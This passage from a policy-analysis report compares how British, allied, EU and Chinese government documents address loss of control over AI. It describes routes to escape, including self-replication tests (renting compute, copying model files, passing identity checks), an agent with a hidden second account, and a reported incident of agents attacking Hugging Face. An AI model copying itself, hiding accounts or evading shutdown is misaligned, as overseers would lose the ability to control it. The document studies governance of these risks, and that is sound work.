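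The strategy has two aims on risk that can conflict. It rules out a "race to the bottom", in which armed forces pursue capability without regard for safeguards. It also calls for a department "prepared to tolerate increased risk" that can develop, test and deploy algorithms faster than its adversaries. Both aims are possible if testing also gets faster. Otherwise, programme managers have to choose between them, and only the second has an objective they must meet.

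The ministry's rules on human control concern force and responsibility. Its five ethical principles, published with the strategy, require clearly defined means of human control over an AI system throughout its life. The ministry also promised to keep "human political control" of nuclear weapons. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but ministers declined. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report from its senior officers for responsible AI, refers to a newer directive on dependable AI and to an ethics panel that had met ten times. Officials could test whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop under these arrangements, but the principles do not call for that test.

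### Bletchley and the paper behind it

In late October 2023, a week before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak published a three-part report on AI risk. One part drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Another part, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, has a full section on loss of control that remains one of the most detailed accounts of the subject by any government.

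The officials described two routes to loss of control. In the first, people hand important decisions to AI systems because "economic and geopolitical incentives" push them to, and because users tend to overrate the systems' reliability. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, taking control back gets harder. The officials compared the problem to climate change, which many people recognise but cannot stop. This route is close to what Bengio and colleagues later described as passive loss of control.

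In the other route, AI systems themselves act to reduce human control. The officials thought a system would need both a disposition to do this and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures. They thought the disposition could come from misaligned goals or a person's instructions, the same two sources Bengio and colleagues later identified. The evidence of capability in 2023 was modest. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that had a built-in opinion, and afterwards they agreed with the model's view considerably more often. No system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet, although agents could carry out some of the steps.

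The civilian officials wrote that loss of control could become catastrophic only if AI systems were given, or gained, some control over high-impact systems "such as military or financial systems". In the same month, the British Army (2023) set out its plan for "adoption of AI at pace and scale" to gain "decision advantage" over opponents, and it aimed to be AI-ready by April 2024. The two texts do not contradict each other, because most military AI at the time sorted data or helped planners, and the Army stressed human-centred AI. But the officials had identified the armed forces as one of the places where a failure of control would matter most.

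The paper had little authority because DSIT, the British science and technology department, stated that it "does not represent government policy". It also presented the opposing view fairly, noting that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, that some saw the subject as a distraction from present harms, and that the scenario was "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) consulted more than 50 experts for an annex on future risks.

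According to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), 28 governments signed the summit's declaration, including those of the United States and China. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The wording is cautious and doesn't describe any person or machine acting, but it separates control problems from misuse and ties them to alignment, which the public text of NSM-25 did not do a year later.

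The declaration is not binding and assigns no work. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) include a discussion entirely about loss of control over frontier AI. The summit's lasting effects came from the AI Safety Institute and the international scientific report. Sunak set up the institute, which became the model for its American counterpart and others. Governments at the summit backed the report, which Bengio went on to lead.

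### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all forms of misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team at the institute, working with the Home Office.

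In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and security.

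Kyle dropped other subjects but kept loss of control. In a written statement about national security, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he cited the first edition of Bengio's report and told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that Britain could not ignore them as it put AI into its economy and critical infrastructure. He called the institute "critical to this mission".

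The institute's research supports him. In April 2025, two months after the institute was renamed, its researchers published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers and keep running. The tests cover 20 families of tasks, such as renting computing power, stealing a model's files and passing online services' identity checks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. Models could rent cloud computers and copy files out of weakly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving quickly.

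RepliBench measures capability, one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for active loss of control. Other work at the institute concerns propensity, including experiments on whether models deliberately underperform in tests. In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems aligned and under control. The fund is small beside a defence budget, but it is public money for this problem, and neither of the American presidential memoranda set any aside.

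The official texts of 2026 lean towards cyber security, though the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published that February with the UK's AI Security Institute as its secretariat, discusses loss of control at length. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), given at its annual cyber security conference, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model had "autonomously found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about. The institute had tested the model and was working with companies on frontier AI. The speech is a warning about misuse, because the model was doing the task it was given and the harm would come from whoever exploited the flaws. The minister proposed that government and industry work together in response.

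### The risk register and the strategies of 2025

The National Risk Register is the public version of the British government's secret assessment of the emergencies the country might face. For acute risks, such as a flu pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, officials estimate likelihood and impact so that emergency planners can prepare. In the 2023 edition, they placed AI among the chronic risks, which build up over time, and listed an increase in disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as possible harms. They moved the chronic risks to a separate analysis in July 2025.

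The label "chronic" fits growing dependence on AI, but an agent that escaped from a test and spread through other companies' computers would be an emergency lasting days. Because the register treats AI as a chronic risk, planners who take their scenarios from it would have none for such an emergency. They could adapt the plan for a large cyber attack, which would cover much of the response but assume a human attacker.

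The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, led by three outside reviewers for the government, made greater use of autonomy and AI an immediate priority for the armed forces. The reviewers were concerned that Britain would lose wars against better-equipped enemies. In its *National Security Strategy 2025*, published the same month, the government planned to create a "digital targeting web" to link weapons and speed up decisions, spend £4 billion on autonomous systems, and devote at least a tenth of the equipment budget to novel technology.

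British officials wrote that the leading countries could achieve technological predominance if they secured a "first-adopter advantage" in fields such as transformative AI. They used the competition frame but adjusted it for a country that cannot win alone. They admitted that Britain could not always be fully independent in AI, so it would build a modest amount of its own computing power and make itself useful to allies, especially the United States.

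Britain's main security strategy sets out an AI agenda with three pillars: more national capacity, faster adoption, and "advancing understanding of the national security risks". The introductory list does not name those risks. The strategy describes the AI Security Institute, which studies loss of control, as a "central plank" of the agenda and the largest government team of its kind in the world. The institute's role is to understand the danger, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model or the armed forces from using one.

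### NATO's principle of governability

NATO defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, and the alliance published a summary of a revised version in July 2024. The strategy's main purposes are to speed up AI adoption, help allied forces work together and protect them from adversaries' use of AI. The revision added more on generative AI, disinformation and testing.

Both versions are based on six principles of responsible use. One of them, governability, closely follows the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which the Political Declaration on military AI also echoes. Under this principle, allies agreed that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

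Governability is the one of NATO's six AI principles that deals most directly with loss of control. It covers logistics agents as well as drones, and it applies whether or not an enemy caused the misbehaviour. Its weakness, which the Pentagon's rules share, is that it does not require allies to test whether they can switch off a system that has a reason to keep running.

In the 2024 revision of NATO's AI strategy, allies set a goal of building an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. The public summary does not specify what the tests would involve. Adoption has moved faster, and in spring 2025 NATO bought an AI system for its military headquarters from the American company Palantir, about six months after stating the need for one.

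### The European Union's two sets of rules

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to address loss of control. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The July 2025 code of practice explains how they can comply and lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

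The code, drafted by independent experts, lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. A developer must look at what its model can do, what it tends to do, and what access and tools it would have once released. These match the three conditions for active loss of control, so testing only for dangerous abilities would cover just one of them. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within days, and the deadlines explicitly cover cases where a model copies its own files out of the company.

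Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duty is mandatory. Meta refused to sign and still has to show that it complies with the law in some other way. The act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties with fines from August 2026.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because those remain matters for member states. The Commission's white paper on European defence, published in March 2025, lists seven areas in which Europe's armed forces have to catch up, one of which combines AI with quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare. The dangers it describes are Russia, dependence on others and rivals' heavy investment.

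The military exemption is narrower than it looks, because armies buy commercial models. A company that sells a model to both hospitals and a ministry of defence must examine it for loss of control before either customer receives it. What the ministry builds around the model is exempt, including the permissions it gives an agent on a military network. This exempt part matters a great deal for loss of control, because a system's access determines how much harm it can do if it misbehaves.

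### France, Canada and Japan

France set up a defence ministry agency for AI in 2024, aiming to become the leading European power in military AI. French ministers have said publicly that they want to avoid depending on American or Chinese technology, and since 2019 they have refused to let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. Both concerns are about control, but neither is about loss of control in the AI safety sense.

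France created an institute for evaluating AI in January 2025. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry, whereas in most countries a civilian department runs such a body. The institute's tasks include analysing systemic risks to national security. Its founding mission does not single out models that evade their operators, but if its evaluators found one, the officials who coordinate national defence would be among the first to know.

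Canada's defence department published an AI strategy in March 2024. The department aims to be ready to use AI across its work by 2030, and it worries most that Canadian forces will fall behind adversaries and become unable to operate alongside allies. In November 2024, the government opened the civilian Canadian AI Safety Institute with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The institute is a partner in Britain's Alignment Project, so some Canadian effort goes directly into research on controlling AI.

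Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, partly because the armed forces cannot recruit enough young people. The ministry chose seven areas for AI, including detecting targets, analysing intelligence and running uncrewed vehicles. It warned staff about errors and bias and insisted that AI should support human judgement. Guidelines issued in June 2025 require officials to review riskier AI-equipped weapons during development and to rule out any that would act without human involvement.

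Japan's most explicit text on runaway AI is the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed on 30 October 2023, under Japan's presidency. The code lists models "making copies of themselves" and training other models among the risks that companies should test for. The United States was part of the agreement, and on the same day Biden signed his executive order on AI, which had its own reporting rule on self-replication.

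### The documents side by side

| Document | Date | Main purpose given to AI | Dangers named | Tasking on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National AI Strategy | September 2021 | Economic and scientific strength | Non-aligned AGI, misuse | Assess long-term risks; no deadline |
| UK Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | Military advantage | Adversaries, accidents, escalation, unspecified "existential" risks | Support for studies; no deadline |
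| UK National Risk Register | 2023 edition | None; it lists risks | Disinformation, lost competitiveness | None |
| UK frontier AI paper | October 2023 | Broad social benefits | Social harms, misuse, loss of control | None; not government policy |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Broad social benefits | Misuse, "issues of control" | None; not binding |
| UK Strategic Defence Review | June 2025 | A more lethal force | Better-equipped enemies | None |
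| UK National Security Strategy | June 2025 | Growth, sovereignty, military strength | Rivals' predominance, wider access to weapons | General: understand the security risks |
| NATO AI strategy | 2021, revised 2024 | Faster adoption, allied forces working together | Adversaries' AI, unintended behaviour | Principle of governability; no test |
| EU defence white paper | March 2025 | Closing gaps in capability | Rivals, dependence | None |
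| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Not a strategy for using AI | Weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, loss of control | Developers must assess and reduce the risk |
| Canadian defence AI strategy | March 2024 | Keeping up with allies and adversaries | Falling behind, unreliable or biased AI | None specific |
| Japanese defence AI policy | July 2024 | Coping with a shortage of personnel | Errors, bias | None specific |

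### Ministries more than countries

The allies' defence documents mostly share Washington's frame, and often its vocabulary. "AI-ready", "pace and scale" and "governable" all have American equivalents that came earlier or at about the same time. Each country adapts the frame to its position. Britain and Canada want to stay useful to the United States, France wants to depend on it less, and Japan needs machines because it is short of soldiers. All of them present the danger mainly as a human opponent or a tool that does not work.

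The allies' civilian officials have been more willing to name the AI system itself as the danger, and they did not simply copy Washington. Britain's 2021 strategy came two years before Biden's executive order. When the Trump administration stopped talking about AI safety in 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute but kept its research on models that act against their operators, and the EU published its AI code of practice five months later. Britain does sometimes side with Washington on international texts. In February 2025 both countries refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, and the British government said the statement did too little on national security.

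The main divide is therefore between civilian and defence ministries. The clearest example is from October 2023, when British civilian officials and the British Army both wrote about AI but from very different starting points. There are exceptions on both sides. The UK defence strategy mentions existential risks, France's evaluators answer partly to a defence secretariat, and NATO, a military alliance, adopted a principle on deactivating misbehaving systems before most civilian governments had one. American documents fit the pattern least well. NSPM-11 requires security agencies to use controllable AI, and the National Security Agency helped write the October 2026 definition of a control incident.

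The main difference between countries is legal force. Only the EU can fine a company for failing to examine a model for loss of control. The British institute has depended on companies' cooperation, as has the American one that Biden told to test new models.

If the invented supply-network agent with the hidden second account had worked at a French army depot, EU law would have required the model's developer to examine it for loss of control, and British testers might have examined it too. But the French army would have decided which servers the agent could reach and how to shut it down, and EU law does not apply to those decisions. NATO's principle requires an off switch but does not require anyone to check whether the agent can get around it.

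## Why do security documents say so little about loss of control?

In Britain and elsewhere, defence ministries write less about loss of control than civilian departments do, most likely because security institutions exist to deal with human opponents. Rivalry between the United States and China also plays a part, but it better explains why governments do little about the danger than why officials rarely mention it.

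### Counting the documents

A few prominent documents could give a false impression of the whole, so a broader survey is useful. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 US federal documents on AI from the AGORA archive, including laws, executive orders, agency papers and bills that never passed. Each document's last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

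A language model scored each document on 24 risks. A score of one meant the document did not mention the risk, and two meant it mentioned the risk briefly without a specific remedy. Three, or "good coverage", meant it set out explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

The category closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It covers systems that deceive people, seek power or copy themselves because of flaws in their design or training.

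| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
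| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

Only 38 of the 684 documents, fewer than 6 per cent, mention AI pursuing its own goals. The sample includes civilian documents, but 415 of the 684 mention national security. Even if all 38 were among those 415, more than nine in ten of the 415 would not mention AI pursuing its own goals.

The count may be somewhat low because two other categories overlap with loss of control. The dangerous capabilities category also covers misaligned systems that cause mass harm, and the human agency category covers people who hand key decisions to machines, which is close to passive loss of control. One document can appear in several rows, so the rows cannot be added together.

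Security documents neglect other subjects too. Environmental harm also appears in 38 documents, and growing inequality in 36. About a quarter of the documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals propose detailed measures, about the same share as for unreliable systems. Loss of control is therefore left out mostly when authors choose which dangers to include, and less when they decide how much to write about each.

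The figure for competitive dynamics looks wrong. Hung and colleagues define this risk as a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. By that definition, the count would mean that more than a third of federal AI documents warn against racing, although many of the best-known ones urge the country to go faster. The language model that did the counting probably also included documents that only describe competition. The project had compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before using one on the whole archive, so mistakes like this could be common.

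The count gives a minor bill the same weight as a presidential order, and the sample ends before NSPM-11 and the October 2026 guidance on control incidents. Hung and colleagues add that some national security documents may be classified. A count of public documents would miss any discussion of runaway AI in them.

The archive behind these figures is mostly American and in English, as MIT's *AI Governance Map* cautions. Studies of other countries use different methods, but they also find that national strategies put ambition first. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found national security objectives in 45 per cent of national AI strategies, most prominently in those of the United States, China and aligned countries. Economic competitiveness and scientific leadership were central almost everywhere.

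African governments are a useful comparison because they are not competing to lead the world in AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of their national strategies, finds that every country it covers presents AI as a means of development. Nigeria ties AI to becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a continental hub. The strategies' coverage of safety is uneven and mostly concerns near-term risks.

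There are exceptions. The Arab Reform Initiative's *AI in the national* analysed the strategies of Egypt, Morocco, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and found six themes, including "AI getting out of control". The researchers chose that label, and it could cover anything from weak regulation to a system that resists its operators. Still, it shows that officials can write about control in a strategy mainly about growth.

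### What officials were asked to do

The simplest explanation is that writers answer the question they are given. The American commissions mostly did, and the African strategies fit this explanation too, since their writers were planning for development and wrote about that.

This explanation is probably right, but it leaves open why members of Congress did not ask about loss of control when they could have.

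Perhaps officials leave loss of control out of security documents because another office is responsible for it. The evidence from the United States and Britain fits this explanation. NSM-25 gave a civilian institute the job of testing whether models could do harm on their own, and the British government did the same.

This explanation does not fit the timing in the United States, though. The American institute did not exist in 2021, so the commission could not have been leaving the subject to it. In June 2026, NSPM-11 ended the order for civilian tests of autonomous behaviour without assigning them to anyone else. Civilian departments do not seem to have been doing the work either, since the federal count includes them and only ten documents in six years set out detailed measures.

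### A threat with nobody behind it

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer summed up how governments judge one another in a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

When analysts calculate threat as capability multiplied by intent, a country with no hostile intent poses no threat, however strong it is. Britain's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but American analysts don't consider them a threat. A runaway AI system fits the formula badly because there is no government whose intentions an analyst could estimate, so analysts are likely to leave the system out or look for a foreign state that might be using it.

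Several orders in NSM-25 focus on threats from foreign actors. One gave officials 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities so that agencies would better identify "foreign intelligence threats" to the American AI industry. Another gave intelligence officials 180 days to list the ways that "foreign actors" could disrupt the AI supply chain. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent and the agent spread to American networks, the incident would not clearly fall under either order.

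Even the order on warning developers assumed that somebody would be using the model. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with a developer if a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly".

Risk managers ask how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, which doesn't require an enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* argues that governments would make more sustainable and cooperative AI policies by managing risks than by identifying threats. But risk managers can overlook loss of control too, as British officials did in the 2023 National Risk Register.

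Security agencies focus on hostile intent out of habit, but they sometimes cover threats that nobody intends. For years the US intelligence agencies included climate change and infectious disease in their annual threat assessment, and the National Intelligence Council listed runaway AI as early as 2021. The 2025 annual assessment left out climate change, so political leadership also affects which unintended threats are included.

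Analysts could adapt Singer's formula without much trouble. Bengio and colleagues' conditions for active loss of control are capability, propensity and opportunity, and propensity corresponds roughly to intent in Singer's formula. But intelligence officers estimate intent from intercepted messages and informants, while estimating propensity requires experiments on the AI system, which few people in an intelligence agency are trained to run.

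### Rivalry between great powers

Securitisation theory tries to explain why governments treat some dangers, but not others, as security matters. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book. They argue that security is a status people give to an issue, and that the size of the danger does not by itself determine whether they do. An actor with authority declares that something threatens the survival of whatever the audience wants to protect, called the "referent object", and asks for extraordinary measures. This declaration, which *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) calls a "securitizing move", succeeds if the audience accepts it.

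After the attacks of September 2001, the US government created a new agency to screen airline passengers. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year, but no president has responded to those deaths with comparable urgency.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, applied the theory to threats to all of humanity. His dissertation examined why states repeatedly fail to act against such threats, according to the abstract reproduced in the tribute *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*. He studied the attempt from 1942 to 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

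Sears argued that two accounts of security compete. In one, the thing to be protected is humanity, which gives the great powers a reason to cooperate. In the other, it is the nation, and each power fears the others more than it fears the shared danger. He thought that which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, on the power and interests of domestic groups that influence the government, and on what political leaders believe.

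The USCC's 2024 proposal fits the national account almost perfectly, because the commission cared mainly about which government would own AGI.

The theory does not easily explain other cases. African governments are not competing with China or the United States for supremacy, yet they also write little about long-term risk, so officials can neglect the subject without a great-power rivalry. Rivalry also did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons, during the Cold War. But the Soviet government then broke the treaty with a large secret programme, which suggests that rivalry affects states' conduct more than their willingness to sign treaties.

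Sears's theory also doesn't predict that security documents would omit loss of control. He defined failure as the absence of extraordinary action, so a government that described the risk in detail but did nothing about it would still count as a failure.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) criticized existing accounts of these failures as too ad hoc. They looked instead at how people think about time, because calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked whether Sears's proposed security policy for all of humanity would protect people or extend the reach of the powerful.

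### China as a test

Rivalry between the United States and China does not explain well why officials say so little about loss of control. It should keep both sides equally quiet, but Chinese civilian documents have been more explicit.

In September 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of ethical risks includes the possibility that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. NSM-25, signed the following month, contains nothing so direct. Version 2.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control part of one of its governing principles.

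Other Chinese statements are similar. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. The national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI risks alongside pandemics and cyber attacks, whereas Britain's risk register treated AI as a slow-moving problem.

The word "controllable" is ambiguous in Chinese documents, as "control" is in American ones. Officials often use it for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The government's May 2025 white paper on national security follows Xi's "holistic" concept, which counts AI among some twenty fields of security and treats political security, meaning the Communist Party's rule, as the foundation. An official who asks for controllable AI may therefore want AI that doesn't rely on American chips, or chatbots that don't criticise the party. The 2024 passage, however,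 is clearly about machines taking control from people.

Chinese military writing is much closer to its American counterpart. The 2019 defence white paper presents "intelligent" warfare as the coming form of war. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, wrote that some of its thinkers expected a "battlefield singularity", a point at which AI makes combat too fast for human minds to follow. They wanted China to be ready for it. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence scholars for CSET in 2024 and found doubts about whether military AI could be trusted. These doubts were mostly about accidents and escalation, like those of the 2021 American commission.

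In China, much as in Britain, civilian bodies warn about loss of control while the armed forces prepare to use AI. Both Chinese groups face the same rivalry, so the rivalry cannot explain the difference between them.

Observers disagree about whether the Chinese statements guide policy. Sceptics can point out that both versions of the framework are voluntary. China's binding rules for generative AI are mostly about content. For developers, this means checking for 31 risks listed in a TC260 document from February 2024, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights. TC260 also published the framework in English, so part of the intended audience was foreign, and a country that is behind in a race gives up little by asking everyone to be careful.

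One reason to doubt such appeals is that China called for a world summit to ban nuclear weapons on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, and then went on building them. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how Beijing has aligned itself with global security causes, including opposition to nuclear weapons and action on climate change.

One reason to take the statements seriously is that the emergency plan is written mainly for Chinese officials, which makes it hard to dismiss as diplomacy. Loss of control also moved from a list of future risks to a governing principle within a year, even as competition with the United States grew fiercer. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Sullivan had made nearly the same argument for NSM-25 three months earlier, and it supports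 adopting AI as much as it supports caution.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared the United States, the European Union and China and found that they had come to describe AI threats in similar terms but still handled them differently. Each government relies on the institutions it already has. China's are best at controlling content, so its regulators could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still spend most of their time on what chatbots say about politics.

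### Who the authors are

Critics of the 2021 commission often suspect industry influence. Several commissioners came from companies that sell cloud computing to the government, and a warning about uncontrollable AI might have led to regulation. The USCC also had a link to industry through Jacob Helberg, a commissioner in 2024, who advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon.

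But not everyone in the industry avoids the subject. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models would have faced the regulation, signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction.

The 2021 commission gave loss of control almost no space even though two of its members understood the problem. In 2009 Eric Horvitz organised a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of the field, including whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Jason Matheny published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.

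The commissioners approved their report unanimously, and fifteen people who must agree on a text tend to drop what only a few of them care about. Nobody has shown that this happened. The commission's papers could show whether anybody proposed a passage on loss of control, and it may be possible to get them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued the commission, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 and 2020 that it had to follow the laws on public records and open meetings. There is no similar way to check NSM-25 or NSPM-11, whose drafting papers are likely to stay closed for years.

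### What officials knew

In 2021 loss of control was mostly a theoretical danger. No AI agent had broken into another company's network, and the commissioners thought general AI was decades away. They could reasonably have given the subject less space than the chip industry. But British officials had the same evidence that year and included the risk of non-aligned AGI in their national strategy.

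After 2023, ignorance of the risk no longer plausibly explains why security documents say so little about loss of control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements by American lawmakers and experts, including a warning that loss of control "could emerge in as little as a few years". In 2024, four senators from both parties called for an assessment of how likely AGI was and how great its risks would be. Later that year, the USCC recommended a race to AGI.

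Evidence still makes a difference when it is vivid enough. Three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American agencies published a definition of incidents in which an AI system violates limits set by its operators. Earlier arguments by experts had not led to such a definition.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that waiting for such evidence is risky. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to argue that in the 1940s people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded that it did. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapon and could no longer easily give it up.

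*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* gives another reason why people neglect dangers they believe in. Surveys found that many Americans thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not call it one of the country's biggest problems because it seemed distant and they felt they could do nothing about it. The same could be true of an official who thinks loss of control is possible but has to write a strategy for the next four years.

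The federal count also fits this explanation. Hung and colleagues found that authors tend to neglect harms that are complex, indirect or cumulative, or that nobody in particular is responsible for. Privacy and computer security get more attention because laws and offices for them already exist. Neither rivalry nor lobbying by AI companies would explain why officials also neglect inequality and interactions between AI agents.

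### Separating the explanations

In October 2023, British civilian officials and the British Army wrote very differently about AI, although they worked for the same government, faced the same rivals and could read the same research. The difference must therefore come from the institutions, and the Chinese documents support the same conclusion.

It is harder to tell which features of the institutions matter. An army has a mandate to win, analysts trained to look for enemies, staff chosen for those purposes, and civilian colleagues who can handle other concerns. These features usually occur together, so comparing ministries cannot show which matters most.

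Four years after the 2021 report, the commission's former chairman, Eric Schmidt, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI worked for the Pentagon. The paper gives loss of control its own section, alongside strategic competition and terrorism, and covers both the gradual erosion of control and "unleashed" AI agents. So a former commission chairman and a defence contractor could both put the subject at the centre of a security strategy. It is again hard to identify the reason for the change. Schmidt no longer had a mandate from Congress, he had a co-author who specialised in AI safety, and the technology had advanced a great deal, and any of these could explain it.

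Congress has since created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, which must report by 31 January 2027 on whether people can override such systems. Its report could help show whether earlier documents left out loss of control because it was outside their mandate. The committee's leaders are defence officials who have the usual training and face the usual rivals, but their mandate includes the question. If they answer it only by describing commanders' approvals, the lack of a mandate was not the only reason for the earlier omission.

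## Does the competition frame make loss of control more likely?

The competition frame probably does make loss of control more likely, mostly where officials treat a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. But official documents influence government departments more than the companies that build AI, and a country that is ahead could in principle use its lead to be careful.

Security institutions leave loss of control out of their strategies largely because of their mandates and habits. Critics of the competition frame think it also adds to the danger. Their argument has four steps:

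1. When a government defines success as a lead over a rival, officials and companies have more reason to hurry.
2. People in a hurry take less care.
3. Less care raises the chance that somebody loses control of an AI system.
4. The loss of control harms the country that won the race as well as the one that lost it.

### Do official documents make anyone hurry?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. It said the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a few talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But it also warned that such talk might lead people to cut corners.

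Ó hÉigeartaigh later came to doubt that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors for Transformer, gives the evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led project would need to. But the five-year plan of March 2026 promises to explore paths to general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build it. There is therefore more reason to doubt that the Chinese government is racing than that Chinese companies are.

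Talk of an AI race could create a real one if the other side believes it. The AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for dominance, came out a few days before the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, relayed to Transformer by an American researcher, but it describes the effect that critics fear.

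The 2021 commission called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and Biden imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. WIRED traced much of the work on the controls to a few people, including Jason Matheny, a member of the commission. The commission's report and its members may both have influenced the controls, and their effects are hard to separate. The controls were also meant to slow China, which is different from speeding up American AI development.

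Companies have used the race to argue against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI", and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan. These examples also support the best objection to the first step, that companies want light regulation and large investments anyway and hurry mainly to beat each other. Official talk of a race may only help them justify this.

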